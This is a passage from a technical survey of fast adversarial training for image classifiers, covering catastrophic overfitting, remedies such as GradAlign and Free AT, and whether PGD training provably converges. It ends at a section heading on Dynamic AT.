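Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden collapse in which accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to 0%. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. Some of their runs used a modified attack, now usually called Fast AT, which takes its single step from a random point $\eta$ in the ball:

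$$\delta=\Pi\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y,w)\big)\Big).$$

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
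| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The collapse also occurs on the training images, so training fails to keep the robust loss down as well as failing to generalise. "Stopped early" means that the program checked PGD accuracy on a small batch of training data and ended training when that accuracy dropped.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on the CIFAR-10 test set. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball around it, which is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the two gradients had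 become nearly orthogonal.

Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. FGSM was therefore solving the inner problem about as well as PGD, which is roughly what Jin and colleagues' theorem on nearly perfect attacks requires. That condition then stopped holding as training continued. A network can lower its loss at the FGSM points either by becoming robust or by becoming so jagged that FGSM misses the bad perturbations, and the training loss falls in both cases. A proof that assumed an accurate attack throughout training would therefore not cover this failure.

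Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse at $\epsilon=10/255$ in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They also proved that alignment in single-layer networks of this kind is at least 0.5 at random initialisation, in the limit of many filters and image patches, which helps explain why FGSM works early in training.

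Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, the perturbation is typically as long as that of plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.35% accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start, both with early stopping. Wong and colleagues had thought that a random start helps because training needs perturbations from the whole ball and not only from its corners. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted ten-step PGD to the corners, accuracy hardly changed (50.64% against 50.48%).

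On CIFAR-10, a random start only raised the largest workable $\epsilon$ from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. But in a single comparison at 6/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, plain FGSM kept 20.6% accuracy while the random-start version collapsed to 0.1%.

### Remedies and explanations

The remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, GradAlign, adds a penalty on poor gradient alignment to the training loss:

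$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y,w),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y,w)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty keeps the loss close to linear within the perturbation ball, which makes FGSM a good attack there. Training is about three times slower than with FGSM alone because the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under 50-step PGD, averaged over five runs without early stopping. Free AT, covered below, is another method that takes little compute.

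| Method | $\epsilon=8/255$ | $\epsilon=16/255$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free AT | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

This is good evidence that alignment matters, but GradAlign has no convergence theorem. The penalty is only one term in a sum, so it isn't guaranteed to stay small, and some runs at 16/255 with too small a $\lambda$ still collapsed.

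Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found a warning sign that takes little compute to monitor, namely low Euclidean length in multi-step Frank-Wolfe perturbations. The Frank-Wolfe method repeatedly maximises a linear approximation and averages the solutions, each of which is a corner of the ball. FGSM is the one-step case. If the gradient signs never change between steps, the average is the FGSM corner and the extra steps have no effect. If a quarter of the pixels change sign between two equally weighted steps, the perturbation at those pixels cancels to zero, leaving only $\sqrt{0.75}\approx87\%$ of the maximum Euclidean length.

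In their FGSM run, this length dropped as robustness collapsed. The drop was visible even with a two-step attack, though that attack fooled the network only 16% of the time. Their training algorithm uses the length to set the number of attack steps. *SORA* (2026) surveys other remedies, which inject noise, adapt the step size or add penalties.

Recent papers disagree about the cause, or describe it at different levels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse like a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. These accounts may be compatible, since both describe what the network has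 learned, regardless of how the optimiser got there.

Pan (2026) studies the optimiser in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, saving the weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole line, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value.

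Pan concludes that the collapse is not an optimisation failure in the usual sense, because the training objective did not get worse. This is true of the loss at the FGSM points, but the method is meant to minimise the robust loss, and the collapse in accuracy under PGD means the robust loss got much worse.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Pan added this rule to a single-step method with extra penalty terms, which had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, although Pan calculates that this is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well. Pan supports the method with three propositions but calls them informal.

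### A theorem for very small balls

None of these mismatches matters much if the perturbation ball is small enough. Ostrovskii and colleagues replace the loss with its Taylor polynomial of degree $k$ in the perturbation, and ask how small the ball must be for nearly stationary weights of this simplified problem to be nearly stationary for the original one. They measure stationarity by the gradient of the Moreau envelope. When $k=0$, the perturbation drops out and the simplified problem is ordinary training. When $k=1$, the simplified problem is the linearised one that FGSM solves.

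Let $D$ be the Euclidean diameter of the ball and $\tau$ the target accuracy. As before, $L_{w\delta}$ measures how strongly the weight gradient reacts to the perturbation. Let $L_w$ be the smoothness constant in the weights and $R_k$ the Lipschitz constant of the $k$-th derivative in the perturbation. For small $\tau$, and up to constant factors, it is enough that

$$D\ \lesssim\ \max\left\{(k+1)\left(\frac{\tau^2}{L_wR_k}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}},\ \frac{\tau}{L_{w\delta}}\right\}.$$

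The first term comes from the error of the Taylor polynomial. The second comes from the change in the weight gradient across the ball, which is at most $L_{w\delta}D$. If this bound is below the tolerance, it hardly matters which perturbation the program uses. For $k=1$, both terms shrink in proportion to $\tau$.

Their algorithm for $k=1$ has two modes. When the weights and the perturbation interact only weakly, it maximises the linear model over the ball and then takes a plain weight step at that perturbation. For the pixel-wise ball around each image, this is FGSM training with full gradients. The theorem says that the best iterate, as judged by a computable criterion, has an envelope gradient of at most $\tau$ after on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps, provided that

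$$200\,L_{w\delta}D\le\tau .$$

This convergence proof for FGSM training loses most of its value because another theorem in the same paper guarantees that ordinary training also works whenever the proof's condition holds. If $24\,L_{w\delta}D\le\tau$, gradient descent on unperturbed images reaches the same accuracy and also takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$ steps.

Training with random noise has the same convergence guarantee as training with FGSM, up to constants, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer an attack to noise. The weight gradient at any perturbation in the ball differs from the clean gradient by at most $L_{w\delta}D/2$. By the earlier inequality for inexact gradients, the error floor for the clean loss is then at most $(L_{w\delta}D/2)^2$ for any choice of perturbations in the ball.

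When the interaction is strong, the algorithm switches to its other mode. In that mode, $\sqrt{L_wR_1}$ replaces $L_{w\delta}$ in the condition on $D$, up to a small correction, so the condition can hold where ordinary training has no guarantee. But the weight step in this mode includes the mixed second derivatives that FGSM training leaves out.

CIFAR-10 is a long way from the small-ball regime. An image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ colour values, and with $\epsilon=8/255$ each can vary over a range of 16/255, so

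$$D=\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx3.48 .$$

For $\tau=0.1$, $L_{w\delta}$ must be at most about 0.00014 to meet the FGSM condition and at most 0.0012 to meet the condition for ordinary training. These limits stay the same when all $n$ images are used, because the joint ball is $\sqrt n$ times as wide but the gradient of the average loss is $\sqrt n$ times less sensitive to the joint perturbation.

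Real networks very probably violate both conditions. Otherwise the weight gradient would be almost the same everywhere in the ball, and adversarial training would be unlikely to improve robustness as much as it does. The problem is worse at higher resolution, because the diameter $D$ grows with the square root of the number of pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, $D$ is about 12.2 even for $\epsilon=4/255$.

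A better proof could not relax the condition much. For $k=1$ and weak interaction, Ostrovskii and colleagues construct losses with a weight that is exactly stationary for the linearised problem but has an envelope gradient of at least $L_{w\delta}D/3$ in the original problem. Similarly, in the example $w\delta-\frac13\delta^3$, FGSM training settles at $w=0$, where the envelope gradient has size 2, or $L_{w\delta}D/2$.

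A quadratic approximation allows a larger ball, with a diameter of order $\tau^{2/3}$, but the number of gradient-type computations rises to roughly $\tau^{-13/3}$. It also needs a Euclidean ball, because maximising a quadratic over a cube is NP-hard in general. Standard adversarial training uses the pixel-wise ball, which is a cube, so it cannot use this approach. The theorems also assume smoothness, which excludes ReLU networks.

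### Free adversarial training

FGSM training needs two backward passes per update. Free AT, which *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) introduced, gets both gradients from a single pass:

1. Compute the gradients with respect to the weights and the perturbation at the current pair $(w,\delta)$.
2. Add $\epsilon$ times the sign of the perturbation gradient to $\delta$, and clip the result to the ball.
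3. Move the weights against the weight gradient from step 1, which belongs to the old perturbation.
4. Repeat $m$ times on the same batch, then carry $\delta$ over to the next batch.

The algorithm makes $m$ times fewer passes through the data, so it uses about as much compute as ordinary training. CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts rose from 33.41% at $m=2$ to 46.33% at $m=8$, and was 45.94% at $m=10$.

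Free AT is simultaneous GDA with a sign step, and it can cycle in the same way. On $w\delta$ with $|\delta|\le1$, $\epsilon=1$ and weight steps of ½, $(w,\delta)$ goes from $(1,1)$ through $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and returns to $(1,1)$ after ten steps. The width of the cycle is proportional to the weight step, so shrinking the steps during training would prevent the cycling here, but this example doesn't prove the same for networks.

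Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that Free AT also collapses, but at larger $\epsilon$ than FGSM. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, all five of their runs at $\epsilon=12/255$ produced a network that predicted the same class for every image.

Most of the proven results about Free AT concern generalisation. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) bounds the expected gap between the robust loss on new data and on the $n$ training images after $T$ weight updates. The bound is of order $(T/n)^a$ for adversarial training with an exact attack and $T^b/n$ for Free AT, where $a$ and $b$ are constants below 1. If $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, only the Free AT bound shrinks as the training set grows.

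The proof for Free AT assumes a smooth, bounded loss, a Euclidean ball, shrinking weight steps and an input gradient that never gets too close to zero. It does not assume concavity. But a small generalization gap does not show that the robust loss on the training images goes down, since an algorithm that never changed its initial weights would have an expected gap of zero. The only convergence argument for Free AT is the small-ball argument, which applies equally to random noise.

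## Does PGD training converge?

Nobody has proved that PGD training, as people run it on image networks, reaches a stationary point of the robust loss. The usual justification, from Mądry and colleagues, relies on a corollary that turned out to be false. A sounder argument shows that the weights become nearly stationary if every attack nearly maximizes the loss and the loss is smooth in the weights. But PGD is not guaranteed to find such attacks, and the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth.

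### Danskin's theorem and its corollary

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify treating the perturbation as a constant in the weight update. Let $f(w,\delta)$ be the loss and $S^*(w)$ the set of worst perturbations at weights $w$, which may have more than one member. Suppose that the perturbation ball is closed and bounded, and that $\nabla_wf$ exists and varies continuously with both arguments. Then the robust loss has a slope in every direction $h$, namely

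$$\Phi'(w;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(w)}\ \langle h,\ \nabla_wf(w,\delta)\rangle .$$

If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, the robust loss is differentiable at $w$ and its gradient is $\nabla_wf(w,\delta^*)$. If there are several, the slope of the robust loss in direction $h$ is the largest of the slopes of $f(\cdot,\delta)$ at $w$ in that direction, taken over the worst perturbations $\delta$.

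Corollary A.2 of the same paper covers both cases. Take any worst perturbation $\bar\delta$ and let $g=\nabla_wf(w,\bar\delta)$. According to the corollary, if $g$ is not zero, then $-g$ is a descent direction, so a short enough step along it lowers the robust loss. The proof is one line:

$$\Phi'(w;g)\ \ge\ \langle g,g\rangle=\|g\|^2>0 .$$

The robust loss rises along $g$, and Mądry and colleagues conclude that it falls along $-g$. That is true of a differentiable function, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions. The theorem actually gives

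$$\Phi'(w;-g)=-\min_{\delta\in S^*(w)}\ \langle g,\ \nabla_wf(w,\delta)\rangle .$$

So $-g$ is a descent direction if the weight gradient at every worst perturbation has a positive inner product with $g$. The gradient at one worst perturbation gives no information about the gradients at the others.

### The counterexample

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using the function $f(w,\delta)=w\delta$ with $\delta$ in $[-1,1]$, whose robust loss is $|w|$. At $w=0$ the loss is zero for every $\delta$, so every perturbation is a worst case. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is 1, and a descent step of size $\alpha$ moves $w$ to $-\alpha$. The robust loss rises from 0 to $\alpha$, however small the step.

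Since $w=0$ is the minimum, no direction could have lowered the loss. A second weight shows that the corollary also fails away from a minimum. Let

$$f(w,\delta)=2w_1\delta+w_2,\qquad |\delta|\le1,\qquad \Phi(w)=2|w_1|+w_2 .$$

At $(0,0)$ every perturbation again maximizes the loss, and choosing $\delta=1$ gives the gradient $(2,1)$. A step of size $\alpha$ then leads to $(-2\alpha,-\alpha)$, where the robust loss is $3\alpha$. Lowering only $w_2$ would have reduced the robust loss.

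Exact ties between worst perturbations with different weight gradients are rare. When the loss is smooth in the weights, the robust loss is differentiable at almost every $w$, and wherever it is differentiable, Danskin's formula implies that all worst perturbations have the same weight gradient. But near-ties cause almost the same problem for training. At $w=0.01$, the only worst perturbation is $\delta=1$. Its gradient gives a descent direction, but only steps shorter than 0.02 reduce the robust loss. A step of ½ raises it from 0.01 to 0.49.

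Near-ties seem to be common in networks, as the random restarts of Mądry and colleagues suggested. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, lecture slides by Cevher, who co-authored the counterexample, also shows attacks on one image from different starting points ending far apart but with similar losses, all well above the loss on the unaltered image. Minimisation also tends to create ties, because lowering the loss at the worst perturbation eventually leaves another one equally bad.

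Still, an algorithm can converge without lowering the loss at every step. In the example with two weights, the step to $(-2\alpha,-\alpha)$ makes $\delta=-1$ the worst perturbation, with gradient $(-2,1)$, so the next step leads to $(0,-2\alpha)$. The robust loss goes from 0 to $3\alpha$ to $-2\alpha$, so the two steps together lower it. In the one-weight example, $w$ alternates between 0 and $-\alpha$ and gets closer to the minimum as the steps shrink. The counterexample disproves the corollary and the argument that each update improves the network, but it does not show that training fails.

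The gradient at any one worst perturbation still has a weaker property: it is a generalised gradient, also called a subgradient, of the robust loss. This follows from a general form of Danskin's theorem, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) state in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*. In that form, the generalised gradients of the robust loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst perturbations. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) draws the same distinction and relies only on the subgradient property when the worst perturbation is not unique.

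### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a repair, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It looks for a direction that lowers the loss at several bad perturbations at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which tested the method on text, writes out the steps:

1. Attack each image in the batch $M$ times from different starting points.
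2. For each $m$, compute the batch gradient $g_m$ at the $m$-th perturbation of every image.
3. Find non-negative coefficients $p_m$ that add up to 1 and make $v=\sum_mp_mg_m$ as short as possible.
4. Move the weights along $-v/\|v\|$.

The vector $v$ is the point closest to the origin among all weighted averages of the gradients. Therefore $\langle v,g_m\rangle\ge\|v\|^2$ for every $m$, so a short step along $-v$ lowers the loss at all $M$ sets of perturbations. In the example with two weights, the gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ give $v=(0,1)$, and the step lowers only $w_2$. In the one-weight example, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so $v=0$ and the method correctly stops.

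This guarantee covers only the perturbations on the list. Each image has its own set of worst perturbations, and the worst case for a batch can be any combination of these. With a batch of eight and $M=3$, the sizes used in the text experiments, there are $3^8=6{,}561$ combinations, and the method uses three of them. It also runs three attacks for each update.

On CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster than PGD training did in the early stages, and its progress was more stable. Latorre and colleagues saw this in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature by its mean and spread over the batch. Cevher describes a further experiment that adds back batch normalisation, ReLU and momentum, which the theory leaves out. With the usual combination of ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues report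 this as a limitation and write that "current theory is unable to explain this".

Batch normalisation may pose a difficulty because it makes the network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch. The inner problem then no longer splits into a separate maximisation for each image, although the standard objective assumes that it does.

Results on text are a reason to be cautious about measured gains. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it by substituting words. The table shows accuracy under one of these attacks, both in its standard form and after the attacker rescaled the model's outputs to correct for overconfidence. Both training methods divided each gradient by its length.

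| Training | Standard attack | Attack with rescaled outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| DDi with PGD | 61.07% | 23.08% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from extreme confidence, which masked the signal the attack needed. Dividing by the gradient's length caused this overconfidence. The DDi model's average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.97% with the division and 96.98% without it. The remaining gap of 1.7 points between the methods is no larger than the spread between runs.

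Stronger attacks during training helped more. Increasing the number of PGD steps per attack from three to seven raised accuracy under the corrected attack from 23.08% to 31.21%. Keeping seven steps but using five perturbations per example instead of three gave 29.92%. These are small experiments on text, but they suggest that attack quality matters more than the number of tied maxima in the update.

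### The claim of global convergence

In their 2022 comparison, Kim and Seo say PGD training has "Global Convergence" when it uses full gradients and the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights. They attribute the result to Mądry and colleagues, by way of Danskin's theorem. In optimisation, global convergence usually means reaching a stationary point from any starting point and sometimes means reaching a global minimum, but Mądry and colleagues do not prove that PGD training does either.

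The paper's corollary concerns the direction of a single update, so it would not imply convergence even if it were true. If the robust loss is $|w|$ and training starts at $w=10$ with steps of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, every step reduces the loss, but the weight approaches 9 rather than the minimum at 0. A convergence theorem needs a rule for the step size and a lower bound on the progress made by each step, and the paper has neither. The paper reports a steady fall in training loss, but that loss is only a lower bound on the robust loss, because a better attack could find worse perturbations.

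Some theorems bound the robust loss itself for certain very wide networks, but their proofs use properties of those networks, not just Danskin's theorem.

### Convergence with a nearly perfect attack

By contrast, Jin and colleagues prove convergence for smooth losses when the attack is nearly perfect. The attack can use any method that comes within $a$ of the largest possible loss, so their theorem covers multi-step GDA if the ascent steps are accurate enough.

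The proof adapts Davis and Drusvyatskiy's analysis of weakly convex functions. Suppose that, for every allowed perturbation, the loss $f$ is $L$-smooth in the weights $w$ and its gradient in $w$ has norm at most $G$. Let $\delta_k$ be the attack's output at step $k$, and let $g_k=\nabla_wf(w_k,\delta_k)$. Each step updates the weights by $w_{k+1}=w_k-\alpha g_k$.

The perturbation $\delta_k$ remains available to the attacker at any other weights $u$, so $\Phi(u)\ge f(u,\delta_k)$. Smoothness and the accuracy of the attack then give

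$$\Phi(u)\ \ge\ \Phi(w_k)-a+\langle g_k,u-w_k\rangle-\frac L2\|u-w_k\|^2 .$$

With an exact attack, $a=0$ and the robust loss lies above a downward-opening parabola that touches it at $w_k$. Weak convexity means that such a parabola exists at every point.

Now let $\hat w_k$ be the point that minimises $\Phi(u)+L\|u-w_k\|^2$. The minimum value is the Moreau envelope $\Phi_\lambda(w_k)$ with $\lambda=\frac1{2L}$, and its gradient is $2L(w_k-\hat w_k)$. Because the robust loss is $L$-weakly convex, the function being minimised is $L$-strongly convex. It follows that $\Phi(w_k)$ exceeds $\Phi(\hat w_k)$ by at least $\frac{3L}2\|w_k-\hat w_k\|^2$. Setting $u=\hat w_k$ in the inequality above gives

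$$\langle g_k,\ w_k-\hat w_k\rangle\ \ge\ L\|w_k-\hat w_k\|^2-a .$$

The update therefore points towards $\hat w_k$, at least roughly, unless the weights are already within $\sqrt{a/L}$ of it. Evaluating the envelope at the new weights, with $\hat w_k$ as a candidate for its minimum, gives

$$\Phi_\lambda(w_{k+1})\ \le\ \Phi_\lambda(w_k)-\frac\alpha2\|\nabla\Phi_\lambda(w_k)\|^2+2\alpha La+\alpha^2LG^2 .$$

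Adding this up over $K$ steps, with $\Delta$ again the most that the robust loss can fall and $\alpha=\sqrt{\Delta/(LG^2K)}$, leads to the theorem:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\|\nabla\Phi_\lambda(w_k)\|^2\ \le\ 4G\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}K}+4La .$$

In the proof, the envelope decreases, up to the two error terms. The robust loss does not have to fall at every step, so the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues does not affect the proof. In the example $w\delta$, a weight that alternates between 0 and $-\alpha$ has an envelope gradient of at most $2\alpha$, well within the bound.

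With random batches, each image's perturbation still depends only on that image and the current weights, so the batch gradient is correct on average. The same bound therefore holds in expectation if $G^2$ bounds the batch gradient's average squared length. The attack's error enters the bound as an average over images and training steps, so a few failed attacks do little harm. But a collapse like catastrophic overfitting, where the attack fails on most images, raises the floor for as long as it lasts.

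The outer loop is close to what people run, apart from momentum and step sizes. The bound on the gradient is a stronger assumption, because a network's gradients can grow without limit as its weights grow, but the assumption is reasonable if the weights stay in a bounded region.

The constants are discouraging. For an envelope gradient of at most $\tau$, it is enough to make each term at most $\tau^2/2$, which requires

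$$K\ge\frac{64\,G^2L\Delta}{\tau^4},\qquad a\le\frac{\tau^2}{8L}.$$

With the illustrative values $G=1$, $L=100$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\Delta=2.3$ (roughly the loss of a ten-class network that guesses), training would need about 150 million updates, or more than 370,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The attacks would also have to come within 0.0000125 of the maximum on average. The bound is a worst case and practical training may need much less, but it does not explain why runs of ordinary length work.

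### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and the perturbation ball

Multi-step GDA converges faster if gradient ascent cannot get stuck. Kim and Seo cite a 2019 theorem by Nouiehed and colleagues for losses that are smooth and satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in the perturbation. If the weights stay in a bounded convex set and the perturbation is unconstrained, multi-step GDA reduces the squared joint measure at a rate of $O(1/K)$, where $K$ counts weight updates.

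Under the PL condition, each gradient ascent step with step size $1/L$ cuts the remaining gap to the maximum by at least a fraction $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa=L/\mu$, so the attack's error shrinks exponentially. With $\kappa=100$, a tenfold reduction takes at most about 230 steps.

The PL condition also rules out kinks. If two worst perturbations had different weight gradients, moving the weights a short distance $t$ in a suitable direction would open a gap between their losses proportional to $t$. But the attacker's gradient at the perturbation with the lower loss was zero before the move and is at most $Lt$ after it, so the PL condition limits the gap to $L^2t^2/(2\mu)$. For small $t$, this limit is smaller than the gap, which is a contradiction. All worst perturbations must therefore have the same weight gradient, and the example $w\delta$ cannot arise.

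Kim and Seo state that neither this theorem nor that of Jin and colleagues applies to PGD training, because PGD training restricts perturbations to a ball. They represent the ball with a function $g(\delta)$ that is zero inside it and infinite outside, but they list both theorems with $g=0$, which means there is no ball.

Kim and Seo are right that the theorem of Jin and colleagues gives PGD training no guarantee, but their reason is mistaken. The proof above uses the perturbation set only to define the maximum, so it works for a cube, a Euclidean ball or a finite list. The theorem doesn't cover PGD training because of the accuracy it requires of the attack.

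For the PL theorem, their objection holds. An image with two pixels shows what can go wrong. Let

$$f(\delta)=-\big(\delta_2-h(\delta_1)\big)^2,\qquad h(t)=3+\tfrac12t-t^2 .$$

Over the whole plane, this function satisfies the PL condition with $\mu=2$. It has a maximum of zero everywhere on the curve $\delta_2=h(\delta_1)$, and gradient ascent with small enough steps always converges to this maximum. When both pixels are restricted to $[-1,1]$, the curve lies above the allowed square, and the attack ends at one of the square's two upper corners. The corner $(-1,1)$ is the global maximum on the square, with a loss of −0.25. The corner $(1,1)$ is only a local maximum, with a loss of −2.25, but PGD with small steps converges to it from every starting point with $\delta_1>\frac14$, a region covering 37.5% of the square.

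A version of the PL condition that takes the ball into account could avoid this problem, but it would have to assume that every perturbation at which projected ascent stops is a global maximum. All such perturbations would then have equal loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues found only similar losses when they ran attacks from different starting points.

### How good are PGD's attacks?

Mądry and colleagues still provide the best evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. They ran PGD on five images per dataset, from 100,000 random starting points for each image, until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Restarting PGD is therefore unlikely to find a much larger loss, but they acknowledge that there may be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

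Training uses shorter attacks than that experiment did. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate under a seven-step attack like the one used in training, but 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% under the training attack, which took 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The training attack therefore missed a perturbation that the longer search found on about one MNIST image in 25.

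Even attacks designed for evaluation often stop too early. Liang and colleagues tested two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness. They ran each for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and recorded when it found its best result. The default step limits were mostly too low, and even the longer limits were sometimes not enough. The best stopping point varied from image to image.

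Liang and colleagues built an attack with a proper stopping test, which measures how far a perturbation is from being stationary and checks whether it satisfies the constraints. The test can detect an unfinished attack, but it can't distinguish a local maximum from a global one because both are stationary.

Bounding the attack's error $a$ for a particular image requires an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. Verification methods can compute one, and subtracting the loss that PGD reached gives a certified upper bound on $a$. But exact methods work only for small networks, and bounds that take less computation are often too loose to be of much use at the accuracy the theorem requires.

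A failed attack can do two kinds of damage. It can produce no update at all, as in an example from Liang and colleagues with one ReLU unit and a squared loss:

$$f(w,\delta)=\max(w\delta,0)^2,\qquad |\delta|\le1 .$$

At $w=1$ the worst perturbation is $\delta=1$, which gives a robust loss of 1. At $\delta=0$, the gradients with respect to the perturbation and the weight are both zero, so the attack and training both stop. The loss is flat for every $\delta$ between −1 and 0, so half of all random starting points give no update. Squaring removes the ReLU's kink, so the kink does not cause this failure.

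A poor local maximum can also push the weights the wrong way. Jin and colleagues' function $0.2\,w\delta-\cos\delta$, with $\delta$ in $[-2\pi,2\pi]$, has two peaks in $\delta$ at $w=0.5$:

| Perturbation | Loss | Weight gradient | Effect of the update on $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.24 (worst) | 1.32 | 0.65 | Lowers it |
| −3.04 | 0.69 | −0.61 | Raises it |

The robust loss is smallest at $w=0$, so an update based on the lower peak moves $w$ away from the solution. Gradient ascent with small steps reaches the lower peak from 49% of starting points.

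To handle local maxima, Mądry and colleagues suggest shrinking the perturbation set to a region where the local maximum is also the global one, then applying Danskin's theorem there. The update then lowers the loss at that perturbation, which is useful if the perturbation fools the network. But the region changes from step to step, so successive updates lower different functions. In the example, the update based on −3.04 lowers the loss on the left half of the interval but raises the robust loss. Without a single function that decreases throughout training, the decreases at each step cannot be combined into a convergence proof.

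### ReLU networks

The convergence theorem also requires a loss that is smooth in the weights. The loss $(1-\max(w,0))^2$, which comes from one ReLU unit and involves no attack, is not smooth because its slope jumps from 0 to −2 at $w=0$. The slope of a weakly convex function can only jump upwards, so the proof fails for this loss even with an exact attack. The general Danskin theorem that Liang and colleagues state does not help either, because downward jumps in the slope violate a regularity condition it requires.

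Mądry and colleagues argue that these kinks do not matter in practice because they form a set of measure zero, which training should never hit exactly. This may ensure that a gradient exists, but it does not justify the convergence rate, because the proof compares the loss at $w_k$ with the loss at $\hat w_k$, and there may be many kinks between the two.

An attack can also seek out kinks. Let

$$f(w,\delta)=\tfrac12w-|w-\delta|,\qquad |\delta|\le1,$$

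which two ReLU units and a linear term can compute. For any $w$ strictly between −1 and 1 the worst perturbation is $\delta=w$, exactly on the kink, and the robust loss is $\frac12w$. Suppose that the attack always stops slightly too low, at $\delta=w-s$. It misses the maximum by only $s$, but the weight gradient is −½ instead of ½, and every update raises the robust loss. Making the attack more accurate does not help unless it hits the maximum exactly. Rounding off the kink over a width of about $s$ would make the loss smooth, but with $L$ around $1/s$, so the error floor of $4La$ would still be of order 1.

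The theory of subgradient methods for tame functions still gives a convergence result for ReLU networks. A tame function is, roughly, one whose graph consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together without infinitely fine oscillation. Networks built from ReLU units, exponentials and logarithms are tame, and so is the largest loss over a perturbation ball. For such functions, every limit point of the weights under the stochastic subgradient method is stationary, meaning that zero is among the generalised gradients there. This requires that the weights stay bounded, that the noise from random batches is well-behaved, and that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

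This result applies only if each update, apart from the noise, follows a true generalised gradient of the robust loss. An exact attack finds the worst perturbation, and it provides such a gradient wherever the loss at that perturbation is differentiable in the weights. With the perturbation held fixed, that loss never exceeds the robust loss and equals it at the current weights, so its gradient there is a subgradient of the robust loss. PGD's approximate attacks do not have this property, as the example with $\delta=w-s$ shows.

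The theory of tame functions describes only the limit of infinitely many steps, so it gives no bound on how far a network is from stationary after a given amount of training. For ReLU networks, stationarity in this sense is also a weak property. For example, the generalised gradients of the loss $(1-\max(w,0))^2$ at $w=0$ form the interval $[-2,0]$. This interval contains zero, so the point counts as stationary, although increasing $w$ would immediately lower the loss.

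## What does Dynamic AT prove, and is its assumption true?

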